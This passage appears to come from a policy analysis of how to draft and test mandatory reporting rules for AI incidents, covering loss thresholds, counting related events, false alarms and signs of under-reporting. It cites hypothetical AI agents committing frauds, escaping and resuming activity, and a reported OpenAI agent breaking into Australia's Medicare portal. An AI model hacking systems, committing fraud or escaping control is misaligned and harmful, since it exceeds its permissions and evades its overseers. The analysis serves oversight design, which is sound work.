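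Lowering the loss threshold makes the fraud reportable, as intended, but it also forces the agency to investigate it, because clause 2 uses the same test as clause 1(a). Suppose AI agents commit 30 frauds a year of between $10 million and $100 million, and the agency has staff for six investigations. It would have to open five times as many investigations as it could finish. The draft should instead use two figures, perhaps $10 million for notice and $100 million for a compulsory investigation. It should also define "loss", because the lower threshold could cover the Hugging Face breach if the word included what the victim spent on cleaning up its servers.

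Counting related events together reduces the total from about 770 notices to five. It also gives the agency grounds to investigate three of the incidents immediately, because ten failures of a control across separate events now count as ten failures within one event. That is a good result for the fifty escapes, each of which would have looked trivial under the original clause 4. Whether it is also a good result for the visa applications depends on whether one control failed every time. The drafter may also think that unprocessed forms don't justify an investigation, but the agency can decline to open one.

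In the visa case, though, the new version would not require a developer that reported the May application to file another report when the model started again in August. The clause needs to require an update whenever the event resumes. That update may be the most important message the agency gets, because it means the first fix failed.

Changing one clause at a time can miss faults that appear only in combination. Suppose the agent had taken the same $40 million by stealing $5,000 from each of 8,000 people, in a separate run for each victim. Lowering the threshold to $10 million would not be enough to catch this fraud, because clause 4 would treat it as 8,000 separate events. Counting related events together would not be enough either, because the total is below the existing $100 million threshold. The draft would catch the fraud only if both changes were made. Three changes make only three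 pairs, so all of them can be tested.

The test set should also include routine events, to show how many false alarms a draft would produce. A developer could supply a few hundred entries from its ordinary logs, with customers' data removed. If clause 1(c) makes 60 of 300 routine entries reportable, it is too broad, even if it catches every breach in the test set.

### Warning signs once the regime is running

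**No reports at all.** Silence may mean that developers are careful or that the threshold is too high, and the agency can estimate which is likelier. If other evidence suggests about three reportable events a year, a year without any would occur by chance about one time in 20. If the evidence suggests ten, the chance is about one in 22,000. (These figures assume that events are independent. AI incidents tend to come in clusters, which makes a quiet year somewhat less surprising.)

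The agency could require a senior executive at each developer to sign an annual statement that the company looked for reportable events and found none. This would give the executive a reason to check how thorough the search was.

An agency that receives too many trivial reports should first sort them by the clause that required them. If 4,000 out of 5,000 come from one clause, it should rewrite that clause. The usual reaction is to raise every threshold, which is often a mistake. In the sample regime, the counting rule caused the excess reports, so raising the loss threshold would not have reduced them.

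**Incidents that officials learn of from victims or the press.** A few such cases are unavoidable, but the overlap between sources can show how many incidents everyone is missing. Suppose that in one year developers report 40 incidents, victims and journalists reveal 20, and ten appear on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also reported half of all incidents, the true total is 80:

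40 × 20 / 10 = 80

The agency knows about 50 of these, so 30 are unreported. The real number of unreported incidents is probably higher, because developers are more likely to report incidents that victims have already noticed, which makes the two lists overlap more than they would by chance.

This calculation only works if outsiders have somewhere to report incidents. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit reports confidentially. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could leave the public's reports unread. This is unfortunate, because the public's reports are the ones that could reveal incidents a developer failed to report.

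**Notices that nobody follows up.** Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and called the way it did so unacceptable (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Both criticisms are fair, but the government was slow too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's security staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox. The agency confirmed the vulnerability the following Tuesday, the same day the notification reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

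OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. That is sensible when someone might exploit a flaw, but far too slow when an AI agent has already done so. A standard form whose first question was whether a model had already entered a system would have distinguished the two cases.

Australia is now expected to make companies report rogue agents, with a role for its signals intelligence agency, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). But a legal duty to send the email would not have made anyone read it sooner. An agency can test its readiness by sending itself a realistic fake notice in the middle of the night, without warning staff, and timing how long someone takes to call the contact number.
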